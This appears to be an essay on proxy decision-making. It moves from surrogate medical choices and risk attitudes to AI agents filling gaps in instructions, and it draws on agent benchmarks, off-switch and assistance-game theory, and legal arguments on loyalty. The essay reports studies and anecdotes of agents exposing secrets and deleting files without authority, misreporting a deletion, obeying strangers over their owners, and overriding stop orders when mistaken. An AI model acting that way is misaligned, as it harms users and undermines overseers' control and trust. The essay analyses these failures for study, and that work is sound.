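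His doctors can't apply either standard to the man from the station, because nobody can describe him as a person or adopt his values. They can only go by what is good for people in general.

### "Best interpretation" and the American order

The UN committee that monitors the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities rejects the best interests standard for adults. *General Comment No. 1* (2014) requires that when significant efforts have failed to determine a person's will and preferences, decisions follow the "best interpretation" of her will and preferences rather than a judgement about her best interests. The committee is mainly concerned with people whom courts and guardians have overruled for their supposed good. It wants states to help disabled people make decisions instead of deciding for them. The comment is the committee's reading of the treaty, and not every state shares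 it. Australia and Canada have declared that they understand the convention to allow someone else to decide for a person in some circumstances.

The *Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act* (2023), a model law that the Uniform Law Commission drafted for US states to adopt, keeps best interests as the last step. Under the Act, a proxy follows the patient's directive and the patient's other goals, preferences and wishes as far as the proxy knows them or can reasonably find them out. If that isn't possible, the proxy decides in the patient's best interest. The proxy must give primary consideration to what the patient is communicating now, including by gesture, and must also consider the patient's values and the risks and benefits of the decision.

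The two approaches are closer than their wording suggests. Suppose a woman with advanced dementia pushes the needle away whenever a nurse tries to start dialysis, and nobody knows what she used to think about the treatment. Under either approach, her proxy has to start with that behaviour. The woman may have a settled objection to dialysis or only a fear of needles, and numbing cream might show which. If the proxy still can't tell, the American Act lets the proxy consider how much longer the woman would live with dialysis. The UN committee would have the proxy rely only on what the woman's behaviour and life suggest she wants.

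The committee's approach helps people who can still express themselves, because it makes it harder for a proxy to call an inconvenient wish unclear and then do what she thinks best. It helps the man from the station less, because he has expressed nothing that anyone could interpret. An interpretation of his will would have to rely on what people usually want, so his doctors would be using another default and attributing the result to him.

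### Not knowing how someone feels about risk

A proxy may know exactly how much the principal values each outcome and still not know what she would choose, because people who agree about outcomes can differ about risk. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two people, Nate and Kate, who each want an assistant to arrange dinner. Restaurant A is exciting but takes no reservations, and they have about a 50% chance of getting a table. Restaurant B is mediocre but certain to have a table. Both value dinner at A more than twice as much as dinner at B, yet Nate would try A and Kate would choose the safer option, B.

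For illustration, let dinner at A be worth 10, dinner at B 4, and no dinner 0. Expected utility weights each value by its probability:

trying A = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

going to B = 4

Nate's choice therefore has the higher expected utility. Many decision theorists would say that Kate is irrational if she agrees with these figures and still chooses B. The philosopher Lara Buchak disagrees. In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017), she argues that values and probabilities don't settle how much a good result in one case should make up for a bad result in another. She adds a risk function, r, which represents how much weight a person gives to benefits they will get only if things go well.

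To calculate risk-weighted expected utility, we rank the outcomes from worst to best. We start with the value of the worst, which the person is sure to get at least, and then add each improvement, weighted by r of the probability of getting at least that much:

REU = u₁ + r(p₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + …

Here u₁ is the value of the worst outcome, u₂ of the next worst, and p₂ is the probability of getting u₂ or better. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the person gives unlikely benefits less than proportionate weight:

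trying A = 0 + 0.5² × (10 − 0) = 2.5

going to B = 4

Kate's choice now scores higher. She still believes that the chance of a table is 50%, but when she decides, she weights a 50% chance of an improvement at a quarter of the improvement's value. She would try A only if the chance of a table were above about 63%, whereas Nate would try it above 40%.

Buchak doesn't think every such attitude is reasonable. Someone who never leaves home because she might die in a car accident may be consistent, but she gives too much weight to the worst case. Buchak admits we can't draw a precise line between reasonable and unreasonable attitudes.

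Most people are at least somewhat cautious. Clatterbuck and colleagues report experiments in which Charles Holt and Susan Laury asked people to choose between safer and riskier lotteries. Depending on the conditions, 56% to 81% were risk averse, 13% to 29% were neutral, and 6% to 15% liked risk.

The same differences matter in medicine. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), by the philosopher Johanna Thoma, compares two treatments for a patient who values every remaining year equally. The first will certainly shorten her life by two years. The second has a 10% chance of shortening it by eighteen years and otherwise has no effect on its length. The expected loss is 2 years for the first and 1.8 for the second, so a risk-neutral patient chooses the second. For a patient with r(p) = p², the second is worth −18 + 0.9² × 18 = −3.42, so she prefers the certain loss of two years.

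### Buchak's rule

Buchak thinks the proxy should use the principal's attitude to risk when it is known. Philosophy and Medicine's *Should doctors take more risks when treating risk seeking patients* reports that Nicholas Makins makes a similar argument for doctors. When the attitude is unknown, Buchak thinks the proxy should assume that the principal has the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason. A proxy who knows nothing of the patient's attitude would therefore choose the certain loss of two years, and an assistant who knows nothing about Kate would book B.

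Buchak supports the rule with an everyday case. A driver who takes colleagues to work discovers that the seat belts in the back are broken. She needs everyone's permission to drive them without belts, but she doesn't need permission to have the belts fixed and be late, even if it turns out that they would all have preferred to take the risk.

The example is persuasive, but it appeals to the intuition that the rule is meant to explain. Buchak (2026) has since argued for a close connection between making risky choices for another person and distributing benefits and burdens across people. Her 2017 article suggests how the two might be connected. We can think of a gamble's possible outcomes for someone as different possible future selves, and of caution as giving priority to the worst off among them. *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020) objects to her use of a similar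 idea for whole societies, arguing that it leads to choices that go against everyone's preferences, including some that guarantee a worse distribution. That objection concerns groups, so it doesn't directly refute a cautious default for one person.

### Is caution the right default?

Clatterbuck and colleagues object that Buchak's rule counts the harm of exposing people to bad outcomes but not the harm of depriving them of good ones. A client whose adviser invests too cautiously is less likely to lose her savings, but she is also less likely to retire comfortably. An adviser who thinks this missed chance matters less than a loss of the same size is already assuming that caution is right.

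The rule also starts from an extreme attitude to risk. Suppose Kate's attitude is r(p) = p^1.2, which is mildly cautious. Trying A is then worth about 4.35 to her, and she would go. An assistant who assumed r(p) = p² would wrongly book B. If most people are mildly cautious, assuming an average attitude would probably fit more of them than assuming the most cautious reasonable one. Buchak could reply that the people who would suffer most from an unwelcome risk have the stronger complaint, so the aim isn't to fit as many people as possible.

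Whether they have the better complaint may depend on whether people care about risk in itself. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine an adviser who secretly gambles a cautious client's savings and wins. If the client was cautious only as a way to get money, she has what she wanted. If she also cares about not having her future gambled with, the adviser has deprived her of something even though he won. A proxy who doesn't know a principal's attitude to risk usually doesn't know whether she cares about risk in itself either.

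Philosophers disagree about whether only ignorance justifies a proxy's caution. Thoma contrasts Buchak with Luc Bovens, who thinks a person may reasonably choose more conservatively for others than those people would choose for themselves, even if their own choices would be rational and fully informed. Thoma also cites a review of experiments, which found that people don't consistently choose more cautiously for others or consistently follow the other person's attitude to risk. Ordinary practice therefore gives Buchak and Bovens less support than the seat belt example suggests.

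Caution is least attractive when every option is bad. Hecht (2021), in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices*, argues that a proxy may sometimes take a risk that even a risk-neutral person would refuse. Suppose a patient will live six months in hospital without an operation. The operation gives her a 10% chance of living fifty months and otherwise kills her. Her expected survival with it is five months, so the operation fails both the neutral rule and the cautious rule. Yet many of us could understand if her daughter chose it because those six months seemed hardly worth protecting. Hecht requires a justification that the patient could accept however the gamble turns out, and thinks this is easier to give when someone is vulnerable and has only bad options. The daughter would still need some reason to think her mother saw those six months the same way.

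### One choice or many

A choice that seems prudent for a single decision can be foolish as a habit. If Kate's assistant arranges a hundred dinners, and the chance of getting a table at one doesn't depend on the others, always trying A will give her a total value of about 500, against 400 for always booking B. The chance that A does worse overall is about 2%. Unless Kate hates being turned away, even a cautious assistant should usually try A, because the good evenings will make up for the bad ones.

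Thoma applies this reasoning to choices that affect different people. A rescue centre can send its team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. Many people would choose the certain rescue, and Thoma thinks this is neither irrational nor immoral. But suppose someone has to set a policy for a hundred such cases. The risky policy saves 150 people on average, compared with exactly 100 for the cautious one. Because the chance that the risky policy saves fewer than 100 is well under half a percent, the cautious policy now seems unreasonable.

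Thoma calls this difficulty the moral proxy problem. When a machine such as a self-driving car makes a decision, it may be acting for the individual who would otherwise have made it, or for the designers and regulators who settle thousands of such decisions at once. Caution can be reasonable from the individual's position, but risk neutrality almost always gives better total results from the designer's. Thoma thinks we have to choose a position before we can say what the right attitude to risk is, and that either choice has a drawback. More people will almost certainly die overall if designers copy individuals' caution, but if designers impose neutrality, they take over decisions in which individuals used to have some freedom.

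A hospital faces the same problem when it sets a default for patients nobody knows. Suppose it must choose between Thoma's two treatments for 10,000 such patients. Under the certain treatment, they will lose 20,000 years of life in total. Under the risky one, about 1,000 of them will lose eighteen years each, for a total of about 18,000. The risky treatment is almost sure to result in fewer years lost, but if all 10,000 patients are as cautious as Kate, they would all have chosen the certain one.

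Kate experiences all hundred dinners, so the good evenings compensate her for the bad ones, but a patient who loses eighteen years gets nothing back when the next patient loses none. The argument from totals is strongest when the same principal experiences all the results. Where each person gets only one, a hospital that chooses neutrality needs to explain why the total should matter more than what each patient would have wanted.

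Anna's sister is deciding once, for one person, so the argument from totals doesn't apply to her. If she doesn't know how Anna felt about risk, then under Buchak's rule she should guard against Anna's worst outcome, but she first has to know which outcome that is. It may be dying when Anna would have wanted to live, or spending years on a machine Anna would have refused. If the sister can't tell, the rule gives her no reason to prefer lifelong dialysis to none. A month's trial of dialysis with an agreed end protects Anna against both outcomes for the time being.

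## What changes when the proxy is an AI agent?

Anna's sister has to work out what Anna wants because Anna can't tell her, but the user of an AI agent is usually awake and easy to reach. Suppose the menagerie owner replaces his agent with a program built on a language model, which reads his instructions and acts through his email, calendar and bank account. If it's unclear whether he wants the pony, the program can send him a one-line question. Guessing is therefore harder to justify than it was for Anna's sister, although some questions still aren't worth a busy owner's time.

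The old agent had worked for the owner for years and knew that he couldn't stand snakes. A language model has learned a great deal about what people in general want, but it has no information about this owner until someone gives it his messages or records. Until then, it can only predict what he wants from what people like him want, as with the statistical predictions of patients' choices.

The old agent's mistakes also affected only one menagerie, but a developer who trains a model to treat silence in a certain way sets a policy for all of the model's users. Suppose users ask an agent to tidy up their accounts and don't mention subscriptions. If the agent cancelled the subscriptions they had stopped using, 90 of every 100 users would gain 1 unit each, and the other 10 would lose something worth 20 units each.

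always cancel: 90 × 1 − 10 × 20 = −110

never cancel: 0

ask first, at a cost of 0.1 per user: 90 × 1 − 100 × 0.1 = 80

An agent that always cancels is right about nine users in ten but still does more harm than good. If it has a million users, it harms 100,000 of them.

Finally, an AI agent takes instructions from others besides the user. The developer that trained the model has shaped how it behaves, and the operator, the business that built a product on it, has usually added instructions the user can't see. For example, the owner may not have said which hay merchant to use, while the operator has told the agent to prefer one that pays commission.

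### What agents do when something is missing

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents respond to gaps in their instructions. It uses 48 adapted computer tasks, such as setting permissions on a shared directory or writing a report from access logs. Each task has one complete set of instructions and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context (such as which file to use) or the constraints (such as which data the agent may not open) are either ambiguous or missing.

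They ran five models (two from DeepSeek, two from OpenAI, and GLM-5.3) in each of four harnesses. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and controls what text it sees. They tried everything three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. With complete instructions, the agents finished the task in 77.0% of runs and kept to the rules in 98.7%. The table gives the results for incomplete instructions.

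| What was unclear | Finished the task | Kept to the rules | Did both | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

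A missing goal harmed the work most, but it also led to the most questions. When constraints were missing, the agents finished slightly more tasks than with complete instructions, but they broke the unstated rules nearly every time and hardly ever asked questions. An agent can't get far without a goal, so it has a reason to stop. But it can finish a task without knowing about a prohibition, and nothing in the task indicates that a rule might be missing.

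The zero in the last row should be read with caution because the researchers scored every run against the complete instructions and counted agents as failing when they broke rules nobody had told them. They had also supplied tools that led to protected material. No proxy, human or AI, can obey an arbitrary rule it has never heard, but some of these rules were not arbitrary. A contractor hired to write a report would probably hesitate to open a file of passwords, even if nobody had forbidden it. When GLM-5.3 ran in the Codex harness without the constraints, it exposed secrets or internal data in 95% of runs, compared with under 1% with the complete instructions.

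The agents complied almost perfectly with complete instructions, which suggests that they will usually follow a rule if they know about it, so asking questions could have helped. Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment, so Huang and colleagues estimated their value by replacing the result of each run that contained a question with the same system's average result under complete instructions. By that estimate, success would rise from 12.5% to 36.6% when a goal is missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when constraints are missing, because so few agents asked about them. Of those that did, about 65% would have succeeded.

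How often an agent asks depends partly on the harness the model runs in. Across the six incomplete conditions, DeepSeek's larger model asked in 47.3% of runs in the NullClaw harness and 3.0% in OpenClaw. A user who chooses a model for its reputation for checking may find that a product built on it rarely checks.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 90 tasks to carry out on a desktop computer with a mouse and keyboard, as a person would. Thirty of the tasks left out something important. In one, the user asked the agent to run a script that tidies up a directory, but the directory contained two scripts. Agents often chose by the file name without looking inside, and the script they ran deleted everything. In another, the user asked the agent to share some notes with someone the user hardly knew, without saying what level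 of access to give. GPT-4.1 left the setting at "Full Access" and shared them.

Across the 30 tasks with something missing, the models set out to act on a risky assumption in 74.0% of cases and carried it through in 42.6%. The researchers kept only tasks that reliably produced such failures, so these figures do not estimate how often agents do this in ordinary use. The "Full Access" case is a single run chosen as an illustration. The standard prompt also told most of the models to return only code or one of three status words, so they could not ask questions. One model's prompt also told it not to ask for confirmation. Developers have since replaced the models in the study, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, with more capable ones.

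The study is more useful for showing what an agent can do when it can't ask. It can look for the answer itself. Opening both scripts would have taken a few seconds and shown which one deleted files. It can also choose the option that commits the user to the least, such as letting the recipient read the notes but not edit them. A reminder may help too. When the researchers added a paragraph telling the models to consider safety and privacy and to reflect before each step, Claude Opus 4's rate of risky assumptions on these tasks fell from 56.7% to 20.0%, while GPT-5's fell only from 86.6% to 73.3%.

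### Preference and permission

The notes example contains two kinds of silence. The user didn't say what she wanted the recipient to be able to do, which is a question about her preferences. She also didn't say whether the agent could let a near-stranger rewrite her notes, which is a question about permission. An AI agent may infer preferences that a user hasn't stated, but it should not take silence about permission as consent.

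Suppose a user tells an agent to book a flight and doesn't mention seats. The agent has to choose a seat to do what she asked. If it wrongly infers from her earlier trips that she likes the aisle, her journey is slightly worse, but she had left that choice to the agent. Now suppose the agent finds a cheaper fare for members of an airline's loyalty scheme, which requires her passport number and permission to share her data. It can book the flight without enrolling her. If it enrolls her because people like her usually would join, it makes a decision she never gave it, and it may be unable to get her data back.

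The absence of a prohibition is also very weak evidence of permission. Suppose 1,000 users ask an agent to organise their files, and half of them would object if it read their private letters. The possibility doesn't occur to most of the objectors, so only 5% of them forbid it. Of the 975 users who wrote nothing about letters, 475 would object.

probability of objecting, given silence = 475 / 975 ≈ 0.49

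The silence lowers the probability from 0.50 to 0.49. As with Anna's silence about dialysis, it would be stronger evidence if nearly everyone who objected wrote the objection down, but people can't list everything a capable agent might do.

An AI agent can still infer permission, as people do all the time, for what the task requires. The driver with the package can buy petrol on the owner's account because the trip requires it, not because the owner would probably be pleased. Similarly, sharing the notes requires giving the recipient some access, so the request authorises the lowest level that lets her read them. It doesn't authorise full access unless something else the user said or did shows that she needs to edit them.

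*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) builds this separation into a theory of AI assistants that stay with a person all day. Ferreira defines the mandate as what the principal has authorised the assistant to do, which she can revoke at any time. Separately, the assistant estimates her condition and what matters to her, which it can only infer and must keep open to correction. If a work alert and a health alert arrive together, the estimate helps it decide which to raise first, but even an accurate estimate doesn't extend the mandate. Ferreira reports no experiments, but the theory helpfully treats waiting, asking and deliberately doing nothing as choices a designer has to plan for, not as failures to act.

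A second objection is that an agent this careful would be useless, because the user would soon do the work herself or approve every request without reading it. But like the menagerie owner's agent, the agent can ask once for permission to take a whole kind of action, such as reading anything in a certain folder or spending up to £50.

The distinction also needs an exception for urgent cases. Suppose the menagerie owner is asleep, the agent sees that someone is emptying his bank account, and it can press a button he never mentioned that freezes his card for an hour. Pressing it protects what he already has, and he can undo it when he wakes, so the agent has good reason to press it and tell him at once. It would have much less reason to move his money to a new account for safety, even if it were equally sure he would approve.

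### Past choices or written instructions?

When the instructions don't cover the user's preferences, the agent needs evidence about them. The user can describe what she likes or let the agent see her past choices. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested which works better for choices involving risk. In early 2026 they asked 267 American adults to choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. Each participant then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose between lotteries on their behalf, and could look back at their own choices while writing. Finally, the participants made 13 new choices themselves, without knowing that the researchers would compare these with the agent's.

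Claude Opus 4.5 correctly predicted 74% of the new choices when it saw the person's 13 earlier ones, 71% when it saw their written instructions, and 65% when it had no information about them. The difference between choices and instructions is small but too consistent to be due to chance. Two earlier choices were enough to match the written instructions, provided they weren't easy ones. Nearly everyone answers an easy question the same way, so you learn little about a person from their answer.

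The instructions seem to have done worse because people find it hard to describe how they choose. Ellis and Huang had Claude write a description of each person from the 13 earlier choices, and an agent that received only this description predicted 73% of the later ones. So most of the information could be put into words, but people often failed to do this themselves. The gap was widest among people whose choices broke the standard rules of expected utility, for instance by preferring one lottery to another and then reversing the preference when the chances of winning in both shrank by the same factor. There was no clear gap among people who showed none of these patterns.

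This supports using adjacent preferences, with some limits. Ellis and Huang give the example of a traveller who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover. If she has twice paid extra to avoid a long wait, an agent with that record has good evidence that she would do so again. But the new lotteries in the experiment were close copies of the old ones, some with only the stakes increased. The result doesn't show that flight choices would help predict pension choices, or that an agent could learn how careful someone is with her health from how she gambles.

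Results also varied widely from person to person. Past choices worked better for 46% of people, written instructions worked better for 28%, and the two did equally well for the rest. Among people for whom one source worked better, only 56% picked it when they had to choose which one the agent would use, which is not reliably better than chance. An agent therefore shouldn't decide between the sources by asking the user which to trust. It could test both against the user's later choices.

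When the two sources conflict, which one an agent follows may depend on the model. Ellis and Huang gave agents both kinds of information and looked at cases where each kind alone would have led to a different prediction. Claude followed the written instructions in 67% of these cases and GPT-5.4 in 49%. Either source could be right about a preference, but the written instructions should determine what the agent is permitted to do. A user who has often approved payments to a supplier and then writes "no more payments without asking me" has changed what the agent may do, regardless of her past approvals.

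An agent that learns from past choices also has to know whose choices they were. If it books aisle seats for a year and then concludes from the booking history that the user prefers the aisle, it has mistaken its own choices for the user's. The user may have accepted those seats only because changing them was too much trouble. The same problem arose when a model learned about Anna from her sister's descriptions.

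The experiment suggests a way to combine the two sources. The agent can infer a rule from the user's choices, write it down and show it to her: "You've twice paid more to avoid a long layover. Should I always do that, up to £100?" She may find it easier to correct a rule than to write one. If she agrees, the agent also has her permission to spend the money, not just an inference about what she prefers.

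### What developers want their models to do

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest AI developers, each publish a document on how their models should behave. In the December 2025 edition of its *Model Spec*, OpenAI ranks instructions by source. Its own rules come first, then those of the businesses that build on its models, then the user's, and last a set of defaults that businesses and users can change. If an instruction doesn't fit an unforeseen case, the model should consider the instruction's purpose and the wider goals of the people it works for. It should weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. For agents that work alone for long periods, OpenAI also wants a shared understanding of what the agent may do, including which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop for approval.

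Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on the model's judgement. Under it, Claude should interpret a request neither too literally nor too liberally and consider the user's deeper aims and unstated standards. If a user raises something that the operator's instructions don't cover, Claude should usually help, within the spirit of those instructions. On long tasks, it should look for ways to keep working without waiting for a person, for instance by making its choices easy to see and reverse. It should take special care before a destructive action, since that is when pausing to confirm is most likely to be worth the delay.

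The two companies largely agree with agency law that a proxy should read instructions in light of their purpose and stay within its authority. They differ in what they rely on when a case is new. An understanding reached in advance lets the user know what to expect, but nobody can foresee every case. The agent can use its judgement in any case, though the user can't inspect that judgement beforehand. An agent needs both. With the permission to spend up to £50 without checking, for example, the user sets the limit and the agent uses its judgement within it.

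Neither company sets a probability above which a model may act without asking, or explains how much weight a user's past choices should have when they conflict with what she says. They also don't fully settle whose wishes should fill a gap when the operator and the user want different things. Anthropic lets operators restrict what Claude does for users but not turn it against users' basic interests. An operator's wish to have its own hotels at the top of every list when the user hasn't mentioned price falls somewhere between the two.

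Publishing a rule also doesn't ensure that a model follows it. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna asked a question in only 6.8% of runs with incomplete instructions, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 13.2%.

### A machine that gains by deferring

Some researchers hoped that a machine might ask for permission without a rule requiring it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues, described what people now call an assistance game. A person and a machine both aim to satisfy the person's preferences, but only the person knows them, so the machine has to learn them from what the person does. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by the same group, applied the idea to a machine that can act at once, do nothing, or propose an action and let the person stop it.

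Suppose the menagerie's AI agent thinks there is a 60% chance that buying a second elephant would be worth 10 to the owner and a 40% chance that it would be worth −10.

buy at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

do nothing: 0

propose it and let the owner decide: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Proposing is best because the owner will stop the purchase exactly when it would be bad for him. The agent gains from his veto because it is unsure what he wants. The result about free evidence applies here, with the owner's decision as the evidence.

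The result depends on the owner choosing well. If he makes the wrong decision 20% of the time, whether the purchase is good or bad, proposing is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 10 = 4, still better than buying at once. If he is wrong 40% of the time, proposing is worth 2, the same as buying at once.

The agent's reason to defer also depends on its staying unsure. Suppose it has studied the owner's messages and is 95% confident that he would want the elephant. Buying at once is worth 9 by its estimate. If the owner makes the wrong decision only 10% of the time, proposing is worth 0.95 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.1 × 10 = 8.5, so the agent expects to serve him better by buying without asking. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, called this the problem of fully updated deference. Once a machine has learned all it expects to learn from a person, it no longer has this reason to defer.

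This matters more because the agent's confidence is not always justified. Ryan Carey showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that a machine with a mistaken model of a person's preferences may ignore an order to stop because it draws the wrong conclusion from the order. The machine is then most likely to override a person when it has misunderstood what he wants.

Assistance games explain why an agent has reason to ask when its instructions leave the owner's preferences uncertain, and why asking becomes less valuable as the agent learns them. But they account poorly for permission, because they treat the owner's veto only as information about what he wants. If the elephant costs half his savings, the agent should get his approval even when it is sure of the answer, because the money is his.

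### How closely must an agent share its principal's values?

In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when a principal should let an AI system decide at all, given that she can't be certain it shares her goals. This question comes before the assistance game. They answer that she should consider how closely its values match hers, how accurate its beliefs are, and its reach, meaning the options it has.

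They prove that a principal can be willing to hand over every possible decision only if she and the system agree almost perfectly. Roughly, if she learned exactly what the system believes and values, she would have to adopt its preferences about every choice. The requirement is much weaker for a limited kind of decision.

In one of their examples, Alice may open a box that holds −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely. She gets nothing if she leaves it shut. Opening it is worth 2 on average, so without help she opens it. Bob, unlike Alice, will learn one amount that the box doesn't hold. If he shares her values, he leaves the box shut when the remaining amounts are −5 and 3, and otherwise opens it. His decisions are then worth about 2.33 to her on average, so she should let him choose.

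But suppose Bob values opening the box either 4 more than Alice does or 3 less, with equal probability. In the first case he always opens it, which is worth 2 to her. In the second he opens it only when he has ruled out −5, which is worth about 1.83. The average is about 1.92, less than the 2 she would get by always opening it, so Alice should decide for herself, even though Bob knows more. If the value he places on opening it is at most 1 above hers or less than 1.5 below, the difference does no harm, because he makes exactly the choices she would make with his information.

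An instruction such as "deal with anything I haven't mentioned" hands over almost every possible decision, so the agent's priorities need to match the user's almost perfectly. "Deal with any scheduling question I haven't mentioned" is much safer. The agent may have odd priorities about other things, but few of them will affect whether a meeting starts at two or three. Access also matters. An agent that can only read a calendar can do little, while one that can also send emails and make payments can help more but also do more damage.

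The framework assumes that both parties maximise expected utility, but Herrmann and colleagues accept that people and neural networks rarely do. It is a guide for Alice in deciding whether to delegate, so Bob can't use it to justify taking over a decision she kept, even if the calculation shows that she should have delegated it.

### Can an AI agent owe a duty of loyalty?

If the agent fills a gap in a way that serves someone else, the user may want a remedy. A human agent who did this would have breached a fiduciary duty. Before AI agents existed, legal scholars had begun asking whether similar duties could apply to digital services. In 2015 Jack Balkin proposed that companies holding large amounts of personal data should owe their users duties like those of a financial adviser. One difficulty was that a platform serves millions of people with conflicting interests and seldom acts for any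 one of them. The idea fits an AI agent that books one person's flights better.

Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, argue that the fit is still too poor. American agency law assumes one principal and one agent, but the model's trainer, the company that hosts it, the developer of the product and the user all shape what an AI agent does. They also argue that AI agents can't fulfil the main duties the law imposes:

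- **Loyalty.** They cite a 2026 study of 23 models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents.
- **Disclosure.** An agent assured a researcher that it had deleted some names, which were still in its working context.
- **Care.** No profession has set a standard of competence for AI agents. One agent reset a whole mail server to delete a single email.
- **Obedience.** One agent recognised that it should consult its owner before carrying out a stranger's request, then carried it out anyway.

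Finally, the threat of losing money, reputation or freedom helps keep a human agent honest, but an AI agent has none of these to lose.

These arguments don't all support the same conclusion. Examples of bad conduct show that current agents are unreliable, which could change. Software has nothing to lose, so there is no point in suing it, but its developer and operator have a great deal to lose. Cheong and colleagues cite other scholars who would hold these companies responsible for an AI agent much as an employer is responsible for an employee. Cheong and colleagues object that courts would have to decide which acts fall within the agent's job. The usual tests, such as whether an employee was pursuing personal ends, make little sense for software.

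Divided control is the most serious obstacle. An agent with undivided loyalty to its user would have to ignore the safety limits its developer had set, and Cheong and colleagues rightly think that would be dangerous. But human loyalty has limits too. A lawyer, for example, may not forge a document for her client. An AI agent could similarly serve its user within limits that the developer disclosed. But it would violate any duty of loyalty if it secretly served the operator wherever the user's instructions were silent.

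Suppose an operator tells its AI travel agent to book partner hotels whenever the user hasn't mentioned price, and doesn't tell the user. DeMott's rule against exploiting gaps in instructions covers this case. By writing that instruction, the operator commits the same wrong as someone who buys ponies from a cousin because the owner's instructions didn't mention ponies. Courts could apply the rule to companies without deciding whether software can be loyal.

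The user would struggle to prove this, because she can't see what the operator wrote. Cheong and colleagues suggest that engineers could build agents that keep records from which others can reconstruct who shaped each action. They also suggest that where a company controls the evidence, the law could require the company to show that it wasn't at fault. Under that rule, an operator that had kept no record of its instructions would lose a case it might now win.
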